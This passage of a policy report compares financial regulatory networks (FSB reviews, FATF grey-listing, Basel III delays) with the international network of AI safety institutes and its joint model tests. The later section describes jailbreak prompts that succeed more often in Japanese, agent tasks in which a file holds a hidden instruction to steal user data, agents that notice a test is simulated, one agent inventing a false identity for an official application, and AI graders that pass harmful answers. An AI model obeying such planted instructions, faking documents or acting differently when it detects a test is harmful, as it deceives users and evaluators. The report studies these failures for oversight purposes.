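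Parts of this package match what the reviewers had asked for, but the reviewers deserve little of the credit. The Swiss government had just put billions of francs of public money at risk to rescue a bank and would very likely have proposed reforms anyway. The review gave ministers an outside opinion to cite in parliament, as IOSCO's list of non-signatories did for securities regulators.

### The 2010 initiative on non-cooperative jurisdictions

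In 2010 the FSB tried something closer to a blacklist when it began to examine how well about 60 jurisdictions, members and non-members, followed international standards on cooperation between supervisors. For securities regulators, the main test was whether they had signed the IOSCO memorandum. The FSB had a wider membership than its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, which had promoted twelve priority standards around the world but excluded the countries whose practices it hoped to change. *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), published by the Brookings Institution, describes this exclusion as a basic problem of legitimacy that weakened those countries' commitment.

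The FSB first approached weak performers in private and offered them a chance to improve. Only those that refused risked being named publicly and having their access to foreign markets restricted. In November 2011 it named two non-cooperative jurisdictions, Libya and Venezuela. Neither was an important financial centre, and Libya was just emerging from a civil war.

The list may be short because the private talks worked, since a government that feared publication had good reason to cooperate first. But the standards concerned cooperation between supervisors, which is easy for a country to accept unless its economy depends on secrecy. The FSB did not use the same procedure against members that were late with expensive reforms, such as higher capital requirements.

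### The strategic review of 2025

By 2025 such delays had become so common that South Africa, which then chaired the G20, asked the FSB to examine how it monitored its members' reforms. The FSB appointed Randal Quarles, its former chair, to lead the work. Four senior officials helped him, including Mark Branson, the head of Germany's financial regulator, who had led the Basel Committee's review of American capital rules.

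The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), draws together 15 years of published monitoring. Quarles concluded that much had gone well but noted a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". Members had generally done best on reforms agreed soon after the 2008 crisis. Some later reforms were still well behind a decade after members agreed to them.

| Area of reform | State of implementation in October 2025 |
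|---|---|
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Largely complete; the remaining gaps are in small markets |
| Pay at financial firms | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Winding up large banks | Extra loss-absorbing capacity in place; gaps in funding and legal powers |
| Money market funds and other investment funds | Uneven, with gaps in rules on sudden withdrawals |
| Basel III | Incomplete, with long delays |

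The derivatives reforms show that a network can get an expensive programme adopted without threatening a penalty, but they date from the years when governments had just paid for the financial crisis. The FSB group suggested that the memory of the crisis had motivated countries and that the COVID-19 pandemic had later distracted regulators, but it deliberately left a proper study of the causes for the next stage.

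It did rule out a lack of monitoring as the explanation. Members had fallen behind despite an active programme of reviews, progress reports and committee discussions, and the FSB had reported the gaps to the G20 year after year. Quarles also stressed that the FSB respects each jurisdiction's right to decide when and how to carry out the reforms it has agreed to, which leaves members free to put them off indefinitely.

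When the FSB presented its annual report in March 2026, it said the next phase would be to identify the causes of the slowdown and find better ways to promote reform (FSB 2026). It had promised when announcing Quarles's appointment that a final report would assess the monitoring tools (FSB 2025). The Bank of Japan (2026) gave notice of the 2026 report in October.

The FSB has meanwhile kept finding gaps. Its thematic review of crypto-asset rules found inconsistencies that let firms take advantage of the most lenient country, according to the FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* page. In October 2026 it published another thematic review, of public backstops, the temporary state funding that keeps a failing bank running while the authorities restructure it. China and the EU were among the jurisdictions with a failing grade, according to *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary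 general, John Schindler. Neither loses a vote, a seat or market access as a result.

### How the FATF evaluates a country

The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other states. It now has around 40 members, and regional bodies modelled on it evaluate most other countries. Its standards are 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should identify their customers, when they must report a suspicious payment, and how the authorities can find out who really owns a company.

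Experts from other countries carry out each mutual evaluation, the FATF's version of a peer review. The team usually includes a prosecutor or police officer as well as financial regulators. It studies the country's laws and then spends about two weeks there interviewing officials, bankers and others who have to apply them. The FATF's members debate the draft report, adopt it and publish it.

The team gives two sets of ratings. It rates the law against each of the 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. It also rates how well the system works in practice, from high to low, on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate their profits. A country with a faultless money-laundering statute can be rated compliant on it and still get a low rating for the outcome if its prosecutors bring two cases a year while drug gangs there earn billions.

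The FATF therefore checks whether national authorities apply the rules, something the Basel Committee's rule reviews leave out. It still doesn't inspect individual banks. The evaluators ask for case files and statistics, and a government has some scope to choose ones that make it look better.

In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, the FATF could place a country under closer scrutiny if it received poor ratings on 20 of the 40 legal measures or low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes. The country then normally had a year to improve. If it did not improve enough, the FATF agreed an action plan with its government and added the country to the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. To get off the list, a country must complete the plan and satisfy visiting FATF assessors.

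South Africa had to meet both tests. After a poor evaluation in 2021, its parliament passed two laws in December 2022 that closed most of the legal gaps. The FATF still grey-listed the country in February 2023, largely because the country had too few serious investigations and prosecutions. It came off the list in October 2025.

The blacklist is for countries that do not cooperate. The FATF calls on governments to make their banks check any business with these countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. In February 2021 the blacklist had two countries, Iran and North Korea, and the grey list had nineteen (Kida and Paetzold 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, IMF working paper). Myanmar moved from the grey list to the blacklist in October 2022.

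### Why banks elsewhere react

Grey-listing works through banks that have never dealt with the FATF directly; the listing itself doesn't restrict transactions. Most banks in smaller countries can't make payments in dollars or euros on their own, so they keep accounts with a large bank in New York, London or Frankfurt, which makes the payments for them. Under this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the large bank may have to answer to its own regulator if one of the small bank's customers is a money launderer.

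Banks can face heavy penalties. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over weak controls against money laundering and breaches of sanctions. Zaring writes that the global rules against money laundering have "supersized" compliance departments at financial firms worldwide. Those departments need a simple way to sort countries by risk, and the FATF's list is public, official and free. The EU also generally adds grey-listed countries to its own list of high-risk countries, and EU law then requires banks to carry out extra checks.

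Suppose a New York bank earns $300,000 a year from handling payments for a small country's banks and spends $100,000 on checking them. If grey-listing raises the cost of the checks to $350,000, the bank loses money and has good reason to close the accounts, which bankers call "de-risking". If its business with a larger country brings in $30 million a year, the same bank can pay for ten times as many checks with little effect on its profit.

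Investors can also react even when no rule requires them to. In what the political scientist Julia Morse calls "market enforcement," investors and banks treat a listing as a quick guide to a country's risk and move their money elsewhere.

### Morse on laws, and the IMF study on capital

Morse tested this idea in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to criminalise terrorist financing as the FATF requires, and found that listed countries were significantly more likely to pass such a law. She also examined banks' cross-border liabilities in 39 countries, ten of which had been listed, between 2010 and 2015. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, she found that listing reduced bank inflows by around 15–16%. Together, the two findings support her explanation better than either would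 alone, because they show both the pressure and the legal change. But listed countries also get an action plan and a lot of attention from assessors, so their governments may have acted partly for those reasons.

Kida and Paetzold studied capital of every kind, including foreign companies' direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank loans. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, nearly all of them emerging or developing economies. The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which put investors off even without a listing. To help separate the two effects, the researchers compared each country with its own past. They also allowed for many other influences on investment, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, and used a machine-learning method called lasso to select the ones that mattered.

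They estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP. Direct investment fell by 3.0% of that GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, including bank loans, by 3.6%. In a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, inflows would drop by $1.9 billion in a quarter.

This drop seems to be temporary. Kida and Paetzold plotted flows around the date of listing and found that inflows fell sharply and then recovered, perhaps because investors overreacted at first. Domestic investors had begun to move money out a few quarters before the listing. Some of the missing money may have reached the country through informal channels, although Kida and Paetzold judged that most of the fall was real.

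In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million a quarter in the same country. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published a listing and found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points, which slow changes in a country's economy can't easily explain. Their estimates are probably lower in part because they tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from adjustments banks had already made during the evaluation.

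| Study | Data | Change after grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows about 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

In earlier research, Kudrle (2009) studied 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect on bank inflows across 126 countries. Both papers that found large effects on capital used quarterly data, which can capture a short, sharp fall that annual figures would blur. Grey-listing usually seems to cost a country foreign money, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

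### Laws passed for show

This kind of pressure makes a government want to get off the list, but not necessarily to stop money laundering. The political scientist Andrew Walter described the problem in *Governing Finance* (2008), which examines how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. He used the term "mock compliance" for cases where a country formally adopts a standard but its regulators and firms carry on much as before. For example, a supervisor might issue strict rules on bad loans and then let well-connected banks ignore them.

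Walter expected mock compliance where a standard is expensive for local firms and outsiders can't easily tell whether they follow it. The government then gets the reward for complying while its firms avoid the cost. Verdier also cites developing Asian states after that crisis as a case where regulatory networks struggled against strong domestic resistance. Japan's treatment of bad loans in the 1990s had the same features, although the Basel Committee had no list on which it could place Japan.

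This weakens Morse's result on laws, because a parliament can easily pass a statute against terrorist financing for show. The FATF's effectiveness ratings are the best available answer to this problem, and because of them South Africa stayed on the list for more than two and a half years after passing its new laws. The FATF has put still more weight on effectiveness in the evaluation round that began in late 2025. But governments can stage results too. A government told to prosecute more launderers can charge couriers and leave their employers alone. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), whose work Lagarda and Verastegui review, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that damage their economies.

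The evidence is also limited to laws passed and money withdrawn, which studies have measured because both leave records. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings concern pressure on governments to comply, and do not show that grey-listing reduces money laundering or the crimes behind it.

### Poor countries and powerful ones

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop in inflows after grey-listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40–70% of what they had lost, probably because a large bank that has closed a small country's accounts has little reason to pay to reopen them. They also cite De Koker and colleagues (2023), who linked grey-listing to lower development aid and less lending by international institutions. A country listed for weak policing can therefore lose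 some of the money it needs to improve its police.

The FATF has partly accepted this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and others with large financial sectors. It will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and will then give them two years instead of one to improve before it lists them.

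Powerful countries have had an easier time. The FATF's first list, in 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, none of them a member. Members have since been grey-listed, including Turkey and South Africa, but no G7 country has. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying companies' true owners, but its results in other areas kept it well clear of the threshold for listing. Congress later required companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in March 2024. A year afterwards the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

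Politics can also keep a country off the blacklist even when it is at odds with most of the members. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine asked the FATF in 2023 and 2024 to blacklist Russia as well, but the members decide by consensus, and the requests failed.

Even if the FATF had grey-listed the United States, it is hard to see who would have penalized it. A bank in Frankfurt can give up its accounts with a bank in Senegal, but it can't do international business without dollars. The FATF's list works largely because American regulators can punish foreign banks, which fits Simmons's emphasis on the dominant market. Banks and investors withdraw from a grey-listed country to protect themselves, so the list needs no central enforcer, the FATF spends nothing on punishment, and governments don't have to agree on sanctions. But someone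 must still have statutory power over those banks, and the pressure works only on countries that depend on them.

Governments could publish a similar list of countries that fail to enforce a frontier AI limit. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and investors would have to act on it, as banks do on the grey list, and they would do so only if their own regulators held them responsible for what their customers trained. The list could be effective against a country that rents computing power from abroad, but a country with its own chips, data centres and capital could ignore it, much as the United States could ignore a grey-listing.

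## Basel III after 2017: when the largest market holds back

American regulators helped write the final part of Basel III, but by December 2026, almost nine years after the agreement, they had still not put it into force. Several other governments postponed parts of the package, citing the American delay as a reason. The package is therefore a good test of how far a regulatory network can align countries' rules when it cannot compel the largest of them.

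The central-bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee endorsed the package in December 2017. It rewrote the standard methods for calculating credit and operational risk and set the output floor under the results of banks' own models. The last big dispute was over the level of the floor. American negotiators wanted it higher than the French did, and they compromised on 72.5%. Banks were to comply from 1 January 2022, with five years to reach the full floor. In March 2020 the governors moved the start to 1 January 2023 so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the COVID-19 pandemic.

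### The American proposals of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the three federal bank regulators proposed American rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They estimated that the rules would raise these banks' combined core capital requirements by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

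Part of the increase came from provisions that Basel did not require. The regulators wanted to stop banks from using their own models for credit risk altogether, and to set the risk weights for home mortgages 20 percentage points above Basel's. For a $400,000 mortgage with a Basel weight of 30%, an American bank would have counted $200,000 of risk-weighted assets instead of $120,000.

Banks' trade associations fought the proposal with television advertisements, some of them during football games, warning that it would make loans more expensive. They also argued that the regulators had broken rule-making law by relying on unpublished data. Civil rights groups objected to the mortgage weights, which they feared would make it harder for poorer families to buy a home.

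In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version. It would have raised the core capital requirements of the largest American banks by 9%, rather than the roughly 19% in the 2023 proposal. It dropped the extra risk weights on mortgages and spared banks with $100–250 billion in assets from most of the changes, though they would still have had to count unrealised losses on bonds they might sell. Barr could not get a majority for it on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, and the three never formally issued it.

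### The American rules in 2026

Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr in June 2025. That September she said the regulators would soon publish a new version. *Fed's Bowman says regulators to unveil Basel capital rule redo* (Schroeder, 2025) described it as more industry-friendly. In February 2026 she told senators that all three regulators had agreed on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Says US Regulators Reached Consensus on Basel Plan* (2026). In March the regulators issued three proposals and withdrew the 2023 proposal. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the change.

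Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, said the new rules would remove overlapping requirements and match capital more closely to risk. The largest American banks currently calculate their risk-weighted assets in two ways and must satisfy the stricter result. Under the proposals, they would use a single set of calculations. AllMind's summary of her speech, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on Basel III*, gives the aim as a modest net reduction in the largest banks' requirements. In less than three years, American regulators had gone from proposing a large increase for these banks to proposing a small cut.

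Hill (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman Says Basel Redo Coming By End Of March* that relief for mortgage lending was one of Bowman's main goals. One change concerns mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to fees for collecting a borrower's payments. These rights can lose value quickly, so Basel III requires a bank to subtract any large holding from its core capital. According to AllMind's summary, the American proposal would instead give these rights a 250% risk weight.

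If a bank has $1 billion of these rights above Basel's limit, the Basel rule cuts its core capital by $1 billion. With a 250% risk weight and a 10% capital requirement, the bank would need only $250 million of capital to cover them. This would depart from the Basel definition of capital, but the Basel Committee leaves that definition out of its new round of peer reviews because reviewers already assessed it between 2012 and 2016. The new grade for the United States would not reflect the change.

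The summary also lists a stricter provision. It would phase in, over five years, a requirement to count some unrealised gains and losses in core capital. Silicon Valley Bank had been able to leave such losses out.

On 1 December 2026 Bowman testified that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date. The March proposal also set no date for banks to comply. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that without a deadline, banks' risk teams will struggle to get the resources to start preparing.

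### How the delay spread

The EU put most of the package into force on 1 January 2025 but postponed the rules for banks' trading books, the securities and derivatives that they hold to trade. The postponed rules replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

For example, take two portfolios and 1,000 equally likely days. Each portfolio loses $10 million on 16 of its 25 worst days. On the other nine, the first loses $11 million a day and the second $100 million. Value-at-risk is $10 million for both, because each has less than a 1% chance of losing more. Expected shortfall is $10.4 million for the first portfolio and $42.4 million for the second, so the second needs far more capital.

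Large European banks compete directly with American ones in this business. EU law allowed the European Commission to postpone the trading-book rules by up to two years if other major markets fell behind. The Commission postponed them by one year in July 2024 and by another in June 2025, both times saying it wanted to keep competition fair while the American rules remained uncertain. In November 2025 it also consulted on softening the rules for up to three years after they start.

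In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the whole package to January 2027, saying that it wanted more clarity about American plans. It had also considered competitiveness and growth, which Parliament had made a secondary objective for the regulator in 2023. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the rules on banks' own trading models by another year, to 2028.

| Rules | First planned start | Start date in late 2026 |
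|---|---|---|
| Basel standard, whole package | January 2022 | January 2023 |
| EU, trading book | January 2025 | January 2027 |
| United Kingdom, most of the package | January 2025 | January 2027 |
| United States | July 2025 | None |

Canada had moved earlier than most, but in February 2025 its regulator stopped raising the output floor, which had reached 67.5%, because it was unclear when other countries would follow. Switzerland, by contrast, introduced the whole package in January 2025, a year after China introduced its own version. The American delay therefore made it easier for other countries to justify postponing, but did not force them to.

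The average effect on banks' capital requirements explains little of this caution. The Basel Committee reported in *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026) that the package's average effect on large international banks' requirements fell in the first half of 2025, as more countries adopted it. Mok (2026) reported in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* that the estimated increase for the very largest banks then rose sixfold in the second half, but only to 1.8%.

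The effects on individual banks vary much more. Mok (2026), in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes*, reports that Barclays expects its risk-weighted assets to rise, which could erode relief it gets from another requirement, while Lloyds expects to benefit twice. Barclays has a large investment bank, and Lloyds is mainly a domestic lender. A government may hesitate over a rule that costs banks little on average if the costs fall on those competing with Wall Street.

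### The default grade for late rules

A member that missed the 2023 deadline also avoided a poor grade, because it had no new rules for the Basel Committee's peer reviewers to assess. To address this, the Committee introduced a default grade in its December 2025 handbook. If a member has not published final rules for every applicable part of a standard by a set date, the Committee grades it non-compliant, the lowest of the four grades, on its website. Once the member publishes the rules, the Committee changes the grade to "to be determined" until reviewers have assessed them.

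The Basel Committee set 1 January 2026 as the date for the leverage ratio and 1 January 2028 for the capital package. No country, including the United States, can therefore be counted as in default on the capital package yet. By January 2028, five years will have passed since the package's revised deadline and ten since the original agreement.

A government can also avoid the default without making any bank comply. If the United States published final rules in 2027 that took effect in 2031, its grade would be "to be determined". Reviewers would later count the delay as a departure from the standard and estimate its effect as of 1 January 2028.

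The EU faces the same kind of assessment, because it is phasing in the output floor more slowly than Basel requires. On that date its floor will be 65% instead of 72.5%. If the standard method gives a bank $160 billion in risk-weighted assets, the EU floor will be $104 billion and the Basel floor $116 billion. The reviewers must also explain how the gap will shrink afterwards.

These grades will take years to appear. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) puts the capital reviews of the United States, the EU and Switzerland in the second quarter of 2029, and Britain's at the end of 2028. If American regulators finish their rules soon, as Bowman expects, the United States will never receive the default grade, and for about two years no peer review will show how closely its rules match the standard.

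The first grades for the leverage ratio came out in October 2026, after reviews of Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. South Korea got the top grade overall and on each part, ahead of Britain and Canada, according to the HuffPost Korea article *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026). South Korea's regulator had amended its detailed rules during the review. The leverage reviews of the United States and the EU should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

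### Whether the network failed or held

Most members have adopted most of the package. By 30 September 2026 three quarters had published all their final rules, and 47% had them fully in force, according to the Basel Committee. The table shows the share of members with each set of rules in force, alongside the Committee's figures from a year earlier.

| Rules in force | September 2025 | September 2026 |
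|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | About 80% | About 85% |
| Credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge on derivatives | Nearly 70% | Nearly 70% |
| Trading-book (market) risk | Nearly 40% | More than 40% |

Nearly all members have announced that their banks must apply the rules by April 2027. If they keep to this, the EU and Britain will have gone ahead even though the United States has no start date. The Committee has also continued its other work. In December 2025 it completed its reviews of two further standards, on stable funding and large exposures, in all member jurisdictions. The last reports found Britain largely compliant with both (Basel Committee, 2025).

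Governments have also continued to treat the Basel text as the standard they must answer to. The European Commission justified its postponements of the trading-book rules as a way to keep competition fair until others caught up, and did not reject the rules. Even Bowman presented the looser American proposals as the "final phase of Basel III". Such statements are easy to make, but they commit governments to a text that reviewers can later compare with their laws.

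However, the adoption figures make the network look stronger than it is. They rely on members' own reports and do not measure whether the rules match the standard. They also count every jurisdiction equally, although eight of the 29 banks that the Financial Stability Board lists as most important to the world's financial system are American. Members are furthest behind on market risk, where the largest banks compete most directly across borders. The *Global Regulatory Coherence Dashboard*, published by the IRSG, a British financial industry group, reports a wider trend towards fragmentation.

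The case that the network failed is therefore strongest for the trading-book rules. The EU and Britain were willing to adopt them if the United States did, so when it delayed, they delayed too. In Basel I, the same dependence on a dominant market had helped to spread a stricter rule. The network could report the problem, but it had no way to make the United States adopt the rules or to compensate European banks for adopting them first.

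On balance, the evidence suggests that the network held together on the rest of the package. Most members introduced costly new rules on lending without waiting for the United States, years after the crisis that prompted the reforms. But the network did not keep to the agreed timetable, and it could not stop American regulators from turning a planned increase in capital into a probable cut.

Delay would matter more for some frontier AI limits. A bank that raises its capital four years late is still safer afterwards. If a waiting period for AI developers began four years late, developers could train several generations of more capable systems before it took effect. Governments could protect their own developers with a clause like the EU's, which would suspend the limit if a major country failed to adopt it. This might make them more willing to agree to the limit, but the country with the leading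 developers could then delay it for everyone by doing nothing.

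## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

When the United States delayed its Basel III rules, other governments could point to a text that American regulators had agreed to. The members of NAAIMES have no such text and have not agreed on a limit for frontier AI. So far they have worked on the earlier problem of how to test an AI model so that testers in different countries get comparable results.

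### Origins and members

The network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It began work in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined after the summit.

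The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and help for countries with less expertise. Each commitment is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members of the Basel Committee undertake to adopt its standards and submit to reviews, but the mission statement contains neither commitment. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), published just before the launch, noted that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The British and American institutes did its secretarial work.

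In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the network took its present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December, along with Britain's new role as Network Coordinator. The 2024 statement had referred to understanding the risks of advanced AI and suggesting solutions. The 2025 announcement put the science of measurement first and presented it as a way to build public trust and encourage people to use AI. This moved the network further from enforcing a limit, although governments would need reliable measurements for any limit that depends on tests.

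China is the most important country outside NAAIMES, although the People's Bank of China sits on the Basel Committee. India and the United Arab Emirates are not members either. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and noted American concerns that China might misuse AI. In 2024 China had no official national institute, but several Chinese organisations did similar work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had built a widely used platform for testing models. A limit on frontier AI that did not apply to Chinese developers would have much the same weakness as Basel I would have had without Japanese banks.

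### The tests of November 2024 and February 2025

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which presented it as a proof of concept in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The American institute ran one of these in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Because Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the institutes could run it on their own computers without asking the developer for access.

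The second exercise, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, had a strand on languages and another on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language strand. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety instructions). Another AI model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people from the institutes then regraded the answers in the languages they knew.

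On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking attempts. Japan's institute found in its own tests that jailbreaking prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

Much of the exercise concerned disagreements between the AI grader and the human graders. They disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common reason was that a model gave a warning and then provided harmful information anyway. The AI grader often accepted such answers because of the warning. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, human graders judged 81 unacceptable, and the AI grader caught only 41 of them. It never rejected an answer that the human graders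 had accepted, so all its errors made the model look safer than it was.

Human graders also disagreed with each other. French and English graders saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their verdicts when they reread an answer. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

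When a model's answers to the same prompt got different verdicts in English and another language, more than 80% of the discrepancies came from real differences between the answers, and the rest came from the graders. This is fairly encouraging for a network that wants its members to trust each other's results, but a model close to a legal limit could still pass in one country and fail in another because of who graded it.

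### The agent tests of July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that their actions had no outside effects. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data. In a third group the request was innocent but risky, for instance because two possible recipients of an email had the same name.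 An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction or asked for clarification.

The better agent passed about 46% of the time on average, and the other about 23%. The better agent's results ranged from 33% to 57% depending on the language. With 156 tasks, chance can move a score of 46% by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference. Some agents also noticed that the situation was simulated. One made up a false identity for an official application while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

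Grading was harder than in the second exercise. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another disagreed on 23–41%. In one case an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI graders judged the request harmless. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI graders passed the agent because it had not finished the task.

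In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes studied how much a tester's choices affect a model's score. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on hacking exercises, first with a common set-up and then with variations. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Making the output more random reduced one model's success but not the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 5 million, barely improved results.

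Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On one of the two benchmarks, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so with 45. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. One institute could report a 20% success rate, while another that gave the model ten attempts and counted any success would report about 89%. Both would be right, but a rule that banned models above 50% would have to specify which figure counted.

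### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models in it, but others often translated prompts, graded answers or analysed results.

| Institute | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
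| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from published reports, which may leave out some of the participants' work. They suggest that only some members have shown they could check another member's result by repeating the test. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The AI graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

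No further joint exercise published by October 2026 was found. The network's joint results therefore cover none of the models released in 2026, the ones a limit on frontier AI would have to address.

### The best-practice document of 2026

The members turned to written guidance instead. In February 2026 they listed eight areas of agreement and five open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should state their purpose in advance and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. The network's first best-practice document followed in July, when members met in Seoul.

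NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for independent testers who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers with software or another AI model. It advises them to define what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that measures it, and check a sample of the automated grades against human judgement. It also advises them to keep full records and look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online.

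A central issue is how hard testers should try to get the best performance from a model. The network advises grading all models the same way but allows different prompts for each, because a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what a model can do. Testers could then adjust the prompts until they happen to suit the test questions, so the guide recommends using separate questions for adjustment and for the final score. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 4, adjust the prompts on 150 and keep 46 for the final score. With 46 questions, chance alone could move a score of 50% by about 14 points either way, so a test meant to decide whether a model may be released would need many more.

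The guide does not cover agents in depth, and it leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not otherwise do. These are among the tests that would matter most for a frontier AI limit. A government that banned the release of models that help novices build biological weapons, for example, would need that last kind of study. The guide also leaves out how to interpret results, which the 2024 mission statement made one of the network's four areas of work.

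The network records its disagreements as open questions and does not say which members took which side. In February the participants had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, whether testers should always start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm, or how to test a complete product rather than just the model inside it. The July guide adds the question of whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough for a tester with little money. Four members have since published their own posts on best practice, several of which take up these questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises testers with limited resources to first ask what decision their results could change. The members plan to work on guidance for agents next.

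### Comparison with the bank test portfolios

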